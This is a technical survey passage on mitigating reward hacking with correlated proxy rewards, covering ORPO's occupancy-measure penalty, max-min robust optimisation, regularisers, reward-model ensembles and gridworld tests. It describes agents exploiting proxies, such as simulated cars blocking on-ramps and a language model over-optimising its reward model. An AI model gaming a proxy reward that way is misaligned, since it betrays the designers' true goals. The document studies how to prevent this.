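Many designers can't list the candidate rewards or say how likely each one is, but they often have a proxy reward and a policy that people already trust, such as ordinary human driving. If the proxy is a fair guide to the true reward in the situations the trusted policy encounters, an agent can pursue the proxy as long as it doesn't stray too far from those situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this idea into a bound on what the agent can lose.

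### Correlated proxies

Let d₀ be the occupancy measure of the trusted policy, which serves as the reference policy. We scale every occupancy measure so that its entries add up to one, and write E₀ for an average under d₀. Now shift and rescale the proxy so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under d₀, and do the same to the true reward. Call the results p and u. The proxy is ρ-correlated with the true reward if

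E₀[ p · u ] = ρ, with ρ > 0.

This condition puts no constraint on states and actions that the reference policy never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it matches how people write rewards, because a designer usually has some typical behaviour in mind. In their traffic simulator, a few automated cars drive among human drivers. The true reward penalises commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two rewards are correlated under normal driving, but an agent that maximises average speed stops its cars on the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then flows freely, while the people stuck behind those cars never arrive. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

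Even a very high correlation doesn't rule this out. Suppose the patch in the grid is harmful, the proxy is the harmless reward, and the reference policy takes the outer route 90% of the time and the middle route otherwise. Each episode lasts ten steps, and an agent that reaches the goal early waits there without reward. The reference policy enters a patch cell on only one step in a hundred, so the proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward. A planner given this proxy still goes straight through the patch and gets −7, while the reference policy gets 1.9 on average.

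### A lower bound on the true improvement

Take a new policy with occupancy measure d. Its gain over the reference policy is g = Σ d · p on the proxy and G = Σ d · u on the true reward, both in standard deviations. We know g and want a lower limit on G. Since p and u average zero under d₀,

g − ρG = Σ (d − d₀)(p − ρu).

Multiply and divide each term by √d₀ and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The right-hand side is then at most the product of two square roots. The first is the root of E₀[(p − ρu)²], which works out to 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ². The second is the root of

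χ² = Σ (d − d₀)² / d₀,

the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Rearranging gives

G ≥ ( g − √(1 − ρ²) · χ ) / ρ.

The agent can't maximise G, so it maximises this lower limit instead. In the proxy's original units, this means maximising J(π, proxy) − λχ, where λ = σ√(1 − ρ²) and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues call the resulting algorithm Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). The penalty is zero when the correlation is perfect and grows as the correlation weakens. If the new policy visits anything that the reference policy never visits, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no protection.

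This rules out the straight route in the grid. Moving entirely to the middle route has a g of only 0.10, less than the penalty of 0.37 (χ is 2.7), so ORPO stays with the reference policy. That is the right decision if the patch is harmful. If the patch is harmless and the designer was merely cautious about ρ, the agent gets a return of 2.4 instead of 6. The bound would allow the move to the middle route only if the designer were sure that the correlation exceeds 0.9993.

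More generally, the bound guarantees an improvement only when g is greater than √(1 − ρ²) · χ. At a correlation of 0.4, g must exceed about 92 per cent of χ, its largest possible value. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every ρ below 1 there are decision problems in which some policy improves both rewards but the lower limit is never above zero. In these problems, an agent that maximises the lower limit is safe but may learn nothing.

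### Why action probabilities are not enough

Developers of language models already keep a trained model close to a reference model, usually by penalising differences in action probabilities. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each action. But over a long horizon, small differences in these probabilities can accumulate and greatly change where the agent ends up.

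Laidlaw and colleagues prove this with a four-state example. The agent can't leave state A or B. The proxy reward equals the true reward in both, at 1 in A and −1 in B. State C has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of −1, and D has the reverse. The agent can move from C to D but not back. With a discount factor of 0.99 and suitable starting probabilities, a reference policy that leaves C with a probability of 1 per cent per step spends 12.5 per cent of its discounted time in each of C and D. The correlation between the proxy and true rewards is then 0.5.

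If the new policy leaves C with a probability of 2 per cent, its time in C falls to 8.3 per cent and its time in D rises to 16.7 per cent. The proxy return per step rises by 0.083 and the true return falls by the same amount. The expected KL penalty is only 0.0003, so it would need a weight of about 250 to stop the change. No fixed weight is enough in general, because if we bring the discount factor closer to 1 and shrink both leaving probabilities in proportion, the KL penalty goes to zero but the true loss doesn't. ORPO's penalty in the example is 0.145, which outweighs the gain in proxy return.

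Similarly, in the glucose simulator used in their experiments, a policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at each step looks much like the reference policy, but over time the patient's blood sugar leaves the healthy range.

The choice of divergence also matters, because χ² can give much more weight than KL to answers that the reference model rarely gives. Suppose a model gives a nonsensical answer 1 per cent of the time and the reference model gives it once in 100,000. That answer adds 0.01 × ln 1,000, or about 0.07, to the KL divergence, but about 10 to χ². For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent, because the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for models that use tools or act over many turns.

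### The worst reward with a given correlation

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from the same definition but applies maximin. Its reward set contains every reward that has mean M and standard deviation V under the reference policy and a correlation of ρ with the proxy. Every reward in the set gives the reference policy the same return M, so maximin is the same as maximising the smallest improvement over the reference policy.

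The constraints on the reward are averages under d₀, but the return is an average under d. A change of measure removes the mismatch. Let L = d / d₀ be the occupancy ratio, which shows how many times as often the new policy visits each pair. Then the return under a reward r is

Σ d · r = E₀[ L · r ].

Liu and colleagues find the worst reward with Lagrange multipliers and confirm the answer with a geometric argument, which is shorter. Treat functions of state and action as vectors, with E₀[f · h] as the inner product of f and h. The constant function 1 and the proxy p are then perpendicular and have length 1. Every reward in the set has the form

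r = M + V ( ρp + √(1 − ρ²) · e ),

where e also has length 1 and is perpendicular to both. The adversary controls only e.

The ratio L splits in the same way, into 1 + g · p + ℓ, where ℓ is the part that neither the constant nor the proxy accounts for. The squared length of L is 1 + χ², so the squared length of ℓ is χ² − g². The adversary does most damage by pointing e in the direction opposite to ℓ. This lowers the reward for whatever the new policy visits more often than the proxy can explain. The worst-case return is

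M + V ( ρg − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²) ).

M and V don't affect which policy is best, so choosing a policy doesn't require knowing them. Underestimating ρ is also safe for any policy that gains on the proxy, because the policy's worst case only improves as ρ rises.

### How the two penalties differ

If we measure the proxy in standard deviations and divide the max-min objective by ρ, both methods maximise g minus a penalty.

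| | ORPO | Max-min |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | g | g |
| Weight of the penalty | √(1 − ρ²) | √(1 − ρ²) / ρ |
| What it penalises | χ | √(χ² − g²) |

At a correlation of 0.4, the max-min penalty has a weight of 2.29, compared with 0.92 for ORPO. But the max-min weight applies to a smaller quantity, which excludes the part of the change that follows the proxy itself. If the new policy shifts its visits exactly in proportion to p, its true gain is certain to be ρg and the max-min penalty is zero. ORPO still applies its full penalty, so at a correlation of 0.4 its bound guarantees a true gain of only 0.21χ, while the exact gain is 0.4χ.

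Liu and colleagues call ORPO's worst-case guarantee weak. They are right about its size, but the weakness doesn't affect its sign. Squaring both sides of ρg > √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²) and rearranging gives g > √(1 − ρ²) · χ, which is ORPO's condition for a guaranteed improvement. Both formulas therefore give the same answer on whether a policy is sure to beat the reference. The two methods can still choose different policies because they rank the possible improvements differently.

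### Rewards built from known features

A set defined by correlation alone contains some strange rewards. If the reference policy visits a state-action pair once in a million steps, the limit on the standard deviation still allows that pair a reward of nearly −1,000. Liu and colleagues therefore offer a second version, Linear Max-Min, which requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features with nonnegative weights. In traffic, these features are speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The adversary then can't lower the reward in one rare state without also changing it in every other state with the same features.

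This version has no simple formula for the worst case. The program first transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and equally scaled under the reference policy, then solves numerically for three multipliers, which determine the worst weights. The transformation introduces a small error because it mixes the features, so requiring the new weights to be nonnegative isn't the same as requiring the original ones to be, unless the features were already uncorrelated. The reference policy's behavior must also vary enough to separate the features.

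A designer can read the weights to decide what to check first. For the max-min policy in traffic, the worst linear reward put almost all its weight on the distance between cars.

### Estimating occupancy ratios

Both methods need the ratio L, which nobody can compute directly in a large environment. They train a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the new policy's state-action pairs from those of the reference policy. Its output D(s, a) minimises

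E_d[ ln(1 + e^−D) ] + E₀[ ln(1 + e^D) ],

where E_d is an average under the new policy. The best possible output is the logarithm of L. A network that can't tell the policies apart outputs 0 everywhere and has a loss of 2 ln 2, about 1.39.

Liu and colleagues found that the network's loss stayed near 1.4 in ORPO's original traffic runs, which means it had learned almost nothing. The penalty ORPO applied in those runs was therefore probably far from the one in the theorem. They trained the network longer in each round, which brought its loss below 0.2 in traffic but raised the total training time from 5 to 10 hours for traffic and from 7 to 37 hours for glucose. They also prove that the error in L shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples. The proof assumes that L has a known upper limit, an assumption that excludes pairs the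 reference policy never visits.

Such pairs are a problem for max-min in any case, since the worst reward there can be arbitrarily low. When measuring worst cases, Liu and colleagues leave out pairs for which the discriminator's output is infinite and report separately how often each policy visits them. In traffic, ORPO spent 0.04 per cent of its time on such pairs and the max-min policy spent none. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the discriminator detected none for any policy, though Liu and colleagues suspect it may have missed them.

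### Results in four environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO on traffic, glucose control, a simulated pandemic, a language model and a tomato-watering gridworld. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political damage from lockdowns, and the glucose proxy counts the cost of treatment instead of the patient's health. For the language model, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward. The table gives median true returns over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

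| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, optimizing the proxy led to reward hacking every time. The occupancy penalty prevented it and achieved about 85 per cent of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic. The action penalty barely changed the pandemic result, and its glucose result was slightly worse than the reference policy's. However, Laidlaw and colleagues got these results by using the true reward to pick the best penalty weight, which a real designer can't do.

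Liu and colleagues avoided this. They trained max-min policies for correlations from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the policy with the best worst-case return. They ran ORPO themselves with the settings its developers recommend. Worst-case returns below are in standard deviations, with the reference policy at 0. True returns for glucose are again in thousands.

| Environment | Chosen ρ | True return, reference | True return, ORPO | True return, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
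|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-min had far better worst cases than ORPO, as expected, since it trains for that measure. On the true reward, each method did better than the other in two of the four environments. In the pandemic environment, ORPO scored below the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Linear Max-Min did best there, at −9.9, and came close to ORPO in traffic, at −675.

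The worst cases also show that max-min training didn't find the maximin solution. A policy that copied the reference would score 0, which is better than every worst case in the table, even though training in traffic, glucose and the pandemic started from the reference policy. Against rewards built from the proxy's features, only Linear Max-Min scored above 0, with 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. When the adversary could use the true reward's features instead, its scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

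Performance depends heavily on the choice of ρ. In traffic, the max-min policy had a higher true return than the reference policy at only two of the eight levels from 0.1 to 0.8, namely 0.3 and 0.4. ORPO, with the corresponding penalty weights, beat the reference policy at six. A policy trained for a correlation of 0.9 should have the best worst-case return at that correlation, but its worst case was −9,330, compared with −22 for the policy trained for 0.3. This again suggests that the optimisation failed.

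Choosing ρ by the worst-case return picked out a good level in traffic. But each level has its own reward set, and the sets for higher correlations are less demanding, so the worst-case returns aren't directly comparable across levels. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value. A designer could also ask people to score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and estimate the correlation from those scores.

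### Other regularisers as robustness

Max-min policy optimisation turned a worst case over rewards into a penalty. It also works the other way round, since many familiar penalties are worst cases over some reward set. In the simplest case, the rewards for the actions in one state may differ from the written rewards r̃ by a vector of length at most α. The lowest expected reward of a policy π in that state is then

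π · r̃ − α‖π‖,

where ‖π‖ is the length of the vector of action probabilities. This length is smallest when all actions are equally likely, so caution about the reward makes the agent randomise. Liu and colleagues credit Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, with proving that decision processes with this kind of penalty, or with an entropy bonus, are robust problems with uncertain rewards. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) extends the equivalence to uncertain transitions. An error in the next-state probabilities can lower the expected future value by at most the size of the error times the length of the value vector, which leads to a second penalty, on the values.

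An entropy bonus works in a similar way. The entropy of π is the smallest value of −Σ π(a) ln q(a) over all distributions q, and the minimum is at q = π. An agent with an entropy bonus of weight β therefore maximises

min over q of Σₐ π(a) [ r̃(a) − β ln q(a) ],

which is a worst case over all rewards of the form r̃ − β ln q. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove more broadly that such agents optimise a bound on a robust objective, and describe the changes in rewards and transitions that it covers. In their experiments, these simple methods did about as well as methods that train against an explicit adversary.

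However, this reward set wasn't chosen because it describes likely mistakes. Since −ln q is never negative, every reward in the set is at least as high as the written one everywhere. If a designer writes the harmless reward for the grid, the harmful reward isn't in the set for any β, so the entropy bonus gives no guarantee against a harmful patch.

A KL penalty towards a reference policy π₀ is more useful in this respect. The same steps show that it guards against rewards of the form r̃ + β ln(π₀ / q), which can be lower than the written reward by up to β ln(1 / π₀). For an action that the reference policy takes 1 per cent of the time, this is a drop of up to 4.6β. The limit is higher for rarer actions, but it grows only with the logarithm of 1 / π₀.

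According to *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), an agent with an entropy bonus can find a robust policy for any reward set if it is given the right reward. But that reward is again the log-policy reward, so somebody has to find the robust policy before they can specify the reward.

### Ensembles and other pessimistic methods for language models

Another approach for language models is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Taking the lowest score applies maximin to a short list of rewards, while taking the average is equivalent to planning with the mean reward. Either method can help only where the models disagree or make independent errors.

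Liu and colleagues compared max-min with training on the average score of an ensemble of five reward models. Training with the ensemble raised the true score from the reference model's 15.97 to only 16.12, compared with 16.32 for max-min and 16.51 for ORPO. Yet the ensemble-trained model scored highest of the three on the small reward model used as the proxy, which is a mild form of over-optimisation. The five reward models shared a pretrained network and training comparisons and differed only in their random seeds, so they probably shared many errors that averaging couldn't remove. Eisenstein and colleagues, whose 2023 method this is, had already concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

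This single test covers only one way to combine scores, so it doesn't show how an ensemble would do if it used the lowest score or more varied models. Liu and colleagues also mention methods that average the parameters of several reward models and methods that make a single reward model more robust. They see the second kind as complementing max-min, since max-min can use a better reward model as its proxy.

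The evidence for penalties is stronger, but it comes from small models. In Laidlaw and colleagues' test, both the KL and the χ² penalty prevented the reward hacking that occurred without a penalty. The χ² penalty did slightly better, 16.94 against 16.81, but the difference is smaller than the KL result's standard deviation of 0.27. The χ² result also varied less between runs. In 2024, Huang and colleagues had separately proposed a χ² penalty for learning directly from preference data, mainly on theoretical grounds.

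In both sets of experiments, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters and the judge was a larger reward model, not a person. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the agent could hack even the larger model with enough optimisation, so a high score from it doesn't guarantee a good answer.

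## How are robust choices tested in gridworlds with occupancy measures?

Gridworlds are small simulated worlds made of square cells. The experimenter writes down a true reward, hides it from the agent, and uses it afterwards to score the agent, whereas the language-model tests had to use a larger reward model in place of the true reward. Gridworlds also have so few states that a planner can find the best possible policy exactly, which shows how much better the agent could have done. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) used gridworlds for these reasons in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. They describe SafeLife, a larger simulated environment, as far too big for exact solvers.

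Researchers also show what an agent did in a grid by colouring each cell according to how often the policy visits it, which gives a map of the occupancy measure.

### From a policy to a map of visits

The occupancy measure of every policy satisfies the flow equations, so the equations have many solutions, which form a polytope. If we fix the policy, there is only one solution, which we can find by solving simultaneous equations.

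Take three cells in a row, A, B and C, and a discount factor of 0.8. The agent starts in A, where its policy moves right half of the time and stays put otherwise. In B, it moves right half of the time, stays a quarter of the time and goes back to A a quarter of the time. In C, it stays for ever. Let x be the discounted number of visits to each cell. This equals 0.8 times the flow into the cell, plus 1 for the cell where the agent starts:

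x_A = 1 + 0.8 (0.5 x_A + 0.25 x_B)

x_B = 0.8 (0.5 x_A + 0.25 x_B)

x_C = 0.8 (0.5 x_B + x_C)

The second equation gives x_B = x_A / 2. Substituting this into the first gives x_A = 2, so x_B = 1, and the third gives x_C = 2. The total is 5, which matches the expected 1/(1 − 0.8). To get the full occupancy measure, we multiply each cell's visits by the probability of each action there. For example, "right from A" gets 1 and "left from B" gets 0.25.

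If each step in A or B has reward −1 and each step in C has reward 3, the return is −3 + 6 = 3. If the reward in C is only 1, the return is −1. The same occupancy measure gives both returns without running the policy again, so testing a policy under a thousand candidate rewards takes only a thousand inner products.

For a grid of any size, let P_π(s, s′) be the probability that the policy leads from s to s′ in one step. The equations are then

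x = μ + γ P_πᵀ x, or (I − γ P_πᵀ) x = μ.

A 10-by-10 grid gives 100 equations, which a laptop can solve easily. An experimenter who doesn't know the transition model can estimate the occupancy measure by counting visits instead. Liu and colleagues record a batch of runs, give a visit at step t a weight of (1 − γ)γᵗ, and average over the runs. This is simple but can miss rare visits. If a policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching some cell in a run, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of 1,000 runs will include it.

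How a map looks depends heavily on the discount factor. The first three steps of a walk account for 66 per cent of the total weight at 0.7, but only 14 per cent at 0.95. If an agent walks somewhere and stops there, the darkest cells may therefore be near the start at 0.7 and at the end at 0.95. Colouring by cell also doesn't show actions, so an agent that stands still on purpose looks the same as one that keeps walking into a wall.

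### What the measures show and hide

The true return is the most direct measure of success, but it covers only one reward. In the earlier grid, the straight route gets the top score of 8 when the patch is harmless, but that score doesn't show that the same route would get −7 if the patch were harmful.

The worst-case return is taken over the whole reward set, so one extreme candidate can lower it even if the agent's behaviour does not change. The largest regret accounts for rewards under which every policy does badly, and it is easy to compute in a grid with a finite list of candidates, but none of the four sets of experiments below reports it.

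Averages over sampled rewards depend on the distribution the experimenter samples from. If the patch penalty is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5, the straight, middle and outer routes average 0.5, 3.5 and 2. If the range is 0 to 1, they average 6.5, 5.5 and 2, so the straight route ranks first instead of last.

The distance between two occupancy measures can be computed without a reward. It is usually the sum of the absolute differences over all states and actions. The returns of two policies differ by at most this distance times the largest absolute value of the reward, so policies with similar occupancy measures do about equally well under every bounded reward.

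However, we can learn very little from a large distance. The outer route in the grid can follow the edges or turn off the middle route at (1,1) and rejoin it at (3,1). Both versions take ten steps, avoid the patch and return 2 whatever the penalty is. But if we count the cells that only one of two routes enters, the first version differs from the middle route by ten cells, the second by six, and the straight route by eight.

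### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence about the true one, in a gridworld called Lavaland. A robot has to reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps add 5 per cent lava, which the designer never thought about, and keep the same ratio of dirt to grass.

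In the two easier versions, the robot has features that identify the terrain. One version has a feature for lava, but the training map gives no evidence about its weight. In the other, two sensors always agree during training, but in the test one reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A robot that relies on the first sensor heads for the lava.

The two harder versions have no lava feature. Each cell produces 50 numbers, drawn from a normal distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer wants to assign a reward of 1 to the target, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. In one version, the designer fits a linear formula for the reward to 1,000 examples of these three terrains. In the other, a classifier labels each cell as target, dirt or grass, and the robot receives the reward for that label. The classifier has no lava label, so it may label a lava cell as the target.

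The score is the share of runs in which the robot touches lava. A robot that inferred a posterior and planned for the worst reward function sampled from it touched lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. It did about as well with the 50 raw numbers as in the easier versions. All methods did worse with the classifier. A map has many lava cells, and misclassifying just one as the target is enough to mislead the robot.

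A robot that ignores lava will still often avoid it by chance. If lava cells were scattered independently, a ten-cell route would touch at least one about 40 per cent of the time. The actual maps group similar cells together, so routes touch lava less often than that.

The score also doesn't measure whether the robot reached the target, so a robot that never moved would score perfectly. This matters because worst-case planning can make a robot stay where it is when it is very unsure. The only new terrain in Lavaland is harmful, so avoiding everything new is always the right policy there.

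Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their planning rule after comparing several rules on the two easier versions, so the results for those versions are somewhat inflated. No human designer took part, and the researchers leave studies with people to future work. In the easier versions, the program drew the written reward at random.

### Grids with reversed arrows

Lazzati and Metelli used 10-by-10 grids to show how an agent behaves when it plans with a reward centroid, the average of the rewards that fit an expert's behaviour. The agent can move in four directions or stay put. One expert walks right for a few steps and then stops, and another acts partly at random. In the new environment, every movement action is reversed, so "left" moves the agent right.

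They compare the centroid policy with a policy that copies the expert's visits as closely as the new grid allows. If d_E is the expert's occupancy measure and D′ is the polytope for the new grid, the second policy comes from

min over d in D′ of Σₛ,ₐ | d(s, a) − d_E(s, a) |,

which is a linear program. The researchers then put the maps of the two policies side by side.

The maps look much alike, because both policies try to repeat the expert's actions in the same cells. The main difference is that the copying policy favors the cells the expert visited most, while the centroid policy treats all visited cells equally. If the agent starts away from the path of the partly random expert, the copying policy heads for the busiest part of that path, while the centroid policy heads for any part of it. Similarly, when an obstacle blocks the way and the discount factor is 0.9, the copying policy walks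 around it. The centroid policy for a maximum-entropy expert stays on the near side at 0.9 and goes around only at 0.99.

Two simpler methods looked worse. One repeats the expert's action probabilities in the cells the expert visited and acts at random elsewhere, which makes little sense when the arrows are reversed. The other plans with an arbitrary reward from the feasible set, and its behaviour was largely unrelated to the expert's.

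Lazzati and Metelli couldn't report a true return because they chose the expert's policy without choosing a true reward for the expert. Their maps show how the centroid agent behaves, but not whether it performs well.

For example, suppose the expert wanted to reach the cell where it stopped, three steps to the right of the start. The centroid reward is 1 for "right" in the first three cells and for staying in the last one, 0 for other actions in those four cells, and 0.2 for every action elsewhere. If the arrows are reversed, so that "left" moves the agent right, it can reach the goal by pressing "left" three times. With a discount factor of 0.7, walking to the goal and staying there scores 1.14 under the centroid reward. The agent scores 2.24 if it instead presses "right" at the start, which moves it one cell to the left, then returns and keeps going back and forth, never reaching the goal.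 With a discount factor of 0.95, going to the goal scores 17.1 and going back and forth scores 12.2, so the agent goes to the goal, as the expert wanted.

The experimenters could have detected this kind of failure with a single number if they had fixed a true reward, but detecting it from the maps alone requires guessing where the expert was trying to go.

### The tomato grid

In the tomato-watering grid, the true reward counts watered tomatoes, and the proxy reward adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler. The reference policy acts at random 10 per cent of the time, so there is room to improve on it. Liu and colleagues compared ORPO with their own max-min method, and also ran ORPO with more thoroughly trained occupancy estimates.

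| | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO, better estimates | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| Worst-case return | 0 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| Time on unseen state-action pairs | 0 | 0.025% | 0.0031% | 0.0010% |

The worst-case returns are in standard deviations of the reward under the reference policy. They exclude "unseen" pairs, which didn't occur in 1,000 runs of that policy.

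Better estimates reduced ORPO's improvement in true return by more than a third and lowered its average over sampled rewards at every correlation level tested. But they improved its worst case and cut the time it spent on unseen pairs to an eighth. This is probably because the more accurate penalty kept the agent closer to the reference policy, which is generally safer but wasn't necessary for this true reward. Liu and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

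Max-min had the highest average over sampled rewards throughout, but this average is weak evidence. It covers only 20 rewards at each level, all made by adding random noise to the proxy on pairs that the reference policy had visited. On unvisited pairs, the evaluation used the proxy itself, although the correlation gives no reason to trust the proxy there.

Liu and colleagues argue that max-min is the most robust method because it spends the least time on unseen pairs. The full worst case includes this time multiplied by the lowest reward such a pair could have. By that calculation, max-min beats ordinary ORPO, but it beats ORPO with better estimates only if an unseen pair can have a reward of about −13,500 standard deviations or lower. A reward that low is doubtful in a tomato grid, and a designer who can put any reasonable bound on the reward would prefer ORPO with better estimates on this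 measure.

As in traffic, the results depended strongly on the assumed correlation. Max-min had a higher true return than the reference policy at correlations from 0.2 to 0.6, but its return was about 1 or less at 0.1 and at 0.7 and above. ORPO did badly at all nine correlation levels when its penalty weight came from the formula for that level, with true returns between 0.11 and 0.84. ORPO's 9.10 in the table comes from the weight its developers recommend. Liu and colleagues conclude that ORPO's users need to search a wider range of weights than the formula gives.

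For max-min, the reported correlation level with the best worst-case return in this grid is 0.4. But when unseen pairs were left out, six of the other eight levels had better worst-case returns, including 0.2, which had a return of −0.72. The 0.4 level beats 0.2 only if unseen pairs can have rewards of about −300 standard deviations or lower. It also has the highest true return, but a designer wouldn't know that. Choosing 0.2 would have done little harm here, since its true return was 7.79.

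### An objective revealed later

Turner and colleagues consider an agent that acts on a doubtful reward for a while and then learns the true one. Planning with the mean reward is no longer enough in this situation, because the agent should also avoid closing off what it may soon need to do. If it learns the true reward R at step 10, its score is the average, over possible rewards and over its own moves, of

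Σₜ₌₀⁹ γᵗ R(sₜ) + γ¹⁰ V_R(s₁₀),

where V_R(s) is the best return it can still achieve from state s. The first part depends only on the mean reward and the visits during the first ten steps. The second part is high if the agent ends those steps in a state from which it can serve many different objectives.

If the agent instead has a fixed probability p of learning the truth at each step, the problem turns into ordinary planning. Turner and colleagues prove that, until it learns the truth, the agent should maximise the reward

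(1 − p) · E[ R(s) ] + p · E[ V_R(s) ]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The higher p is, the more the agent should care about keeping its options open.

Their experiments use two small grids in which the written reward is 1 for each step at the goal and 0 elsewhere. In the grid called Options, the agent can push a crate into a corner on its way, and nobody can get it out again. In Damage, a person paces back and forth across the agent's path. One agent simply maximises the written reward. The other uses attainable utility preservation (AUP), an earlier method, which subtracts a penalty from the reward for each action a:

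(λ / n) Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could get under the i-th of n random rewards after taking action a in state s. The agent is therefore penalized for any action that makes it better or worse able to pursue other goals. Turner and colleagues used 20 random rewards and a λ of 0.01. The table shows AUP's score minus the other agent's.

| Objective revealed at step 10 | Options | Damage |
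|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random rewards: share in which AUP does better | 78% | 49% |
| 1,000 random rewards: mean advantage | 15.6 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 random rewards: median advantage | 10.3 | −0.03 |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite of that objective | −2 | −20 |

The discount factor is 0.996, so a reward between 0 and 1 per step can add up to at most 250. AUP's mean advantage in Options is about 6 per cent of that. The much larger figures for the intended objective come mostly from its penalty for the side effect, which is 2 per step and adds up to as much as 500. Only the AUP agent avoids this penalty. The last row shows that the AUP agent loses little reward even if the designer turns out to want the side effect, because the agent can still cause it after step 10.

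These tests favour AUP in two ways. Its developers designed it to pass exactly these two grids, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. It also computes its penalty using random rewards drawn from the same distribution as the 1,000 test rewards.

Turner and colleagues don't know why the random rewards hardly separate the two agents in Damage. One possible reason is that the agent can still go anywhere after bumping into the person, whereas a crate pushed into a corner can't be moved out again. If so, the average over random rewards measures lost options, and an agent can hurt somebody without losing any. An experimenter who reported only this average would have rated an agent that bumps into people about as highly as one that doesn't.

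### What carries over to larger systems

Exact calculations are the first thing an experimenter has to give up as the number of states grows. Suppose a 10-by-10 grid contains 20 objects, each either in its place or moved. The agent's position and the objects together give about 100 million states, too many to solve one equation per state. The experimenter then has to estimate occupancy measures from recorded runs, which introduces errors. Lazzati and Metelli's centroid method has the same limit, since it currently needs a table with an entry for every state and action.

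In a gridworld, the experimenter also decides what the agent can observe. Lavaland's harder versions don't label lava, but they draw the robot's observations of it from a separate distribution, so a cautious robot can tell that something is unfamiliar. A real sensor may give almost the same readings for a safe surface and a dangerous one, in which case a robot that is cautious about the reward can avoid the dangerous surface only by avoiding both.

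The same person usually writes the true reward and the candidates, often using the same features, so the true reward is likely to be in the reward set or very close to something in it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example of how easily this can fail to hold. If the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them would express what the designer wants.

Testing on more grids makes it harder to tune a method to one layout. The 2026 tests of QVIRL, for instance, averaged over 100 random gridworlds, but the experimenters still drew the true rewards from a distribution they had chosen.

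Failures in gridworlds are easier to generalise than successes. The centroid agent that moves back and forth beside the start has an exact centroid, an exact transition model and a perfect planner, so more data or computing power wouldn't help it. A success such as avoiding lava may depend on conditions the experimenter arranged, and only tests without those conditions can show how much they mattered.

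## What happens when the true reward lies outside the set?

Every guarantee so far assumes that the true reward is one of the candidates. An experimenter who writes both the true reward and the candidates can make sure of this, but a designer can't.

Suppose the patch penalty is really 7, but someone walks the middle route in the grid and the program assumes that this person is optimal. The program then keeps only penalties from 1 to 4, so it computes that the middle route has no regret. The route's true return is −1, which is 3 less than the outer route's.

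If the true reward lies close to the set, the guarantees are wrong by a limited amount. Suppose it differs from some member of the set by at most δ in every entry. A policy's returns under the two rewards then differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), because its discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ). A maximin guarantee can be too high by at most that amount, and a bound on regret can be too low by at most twice as much, since the best policy's return may be off as well. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.1, these limits are 10 and 20. But a small mistake about the evidence can put the true reward far outside the set.

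### A wrong model of the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a behavioural model, a rule that specifies which policy a person with a given reward would follow. In the usual models, people are optimal or noisily optimal. Skalse and Abate point out that human data differ detectably from data generated by these models. People also seem to discount hyperbolically and to care about risk, and the usual models include neither.

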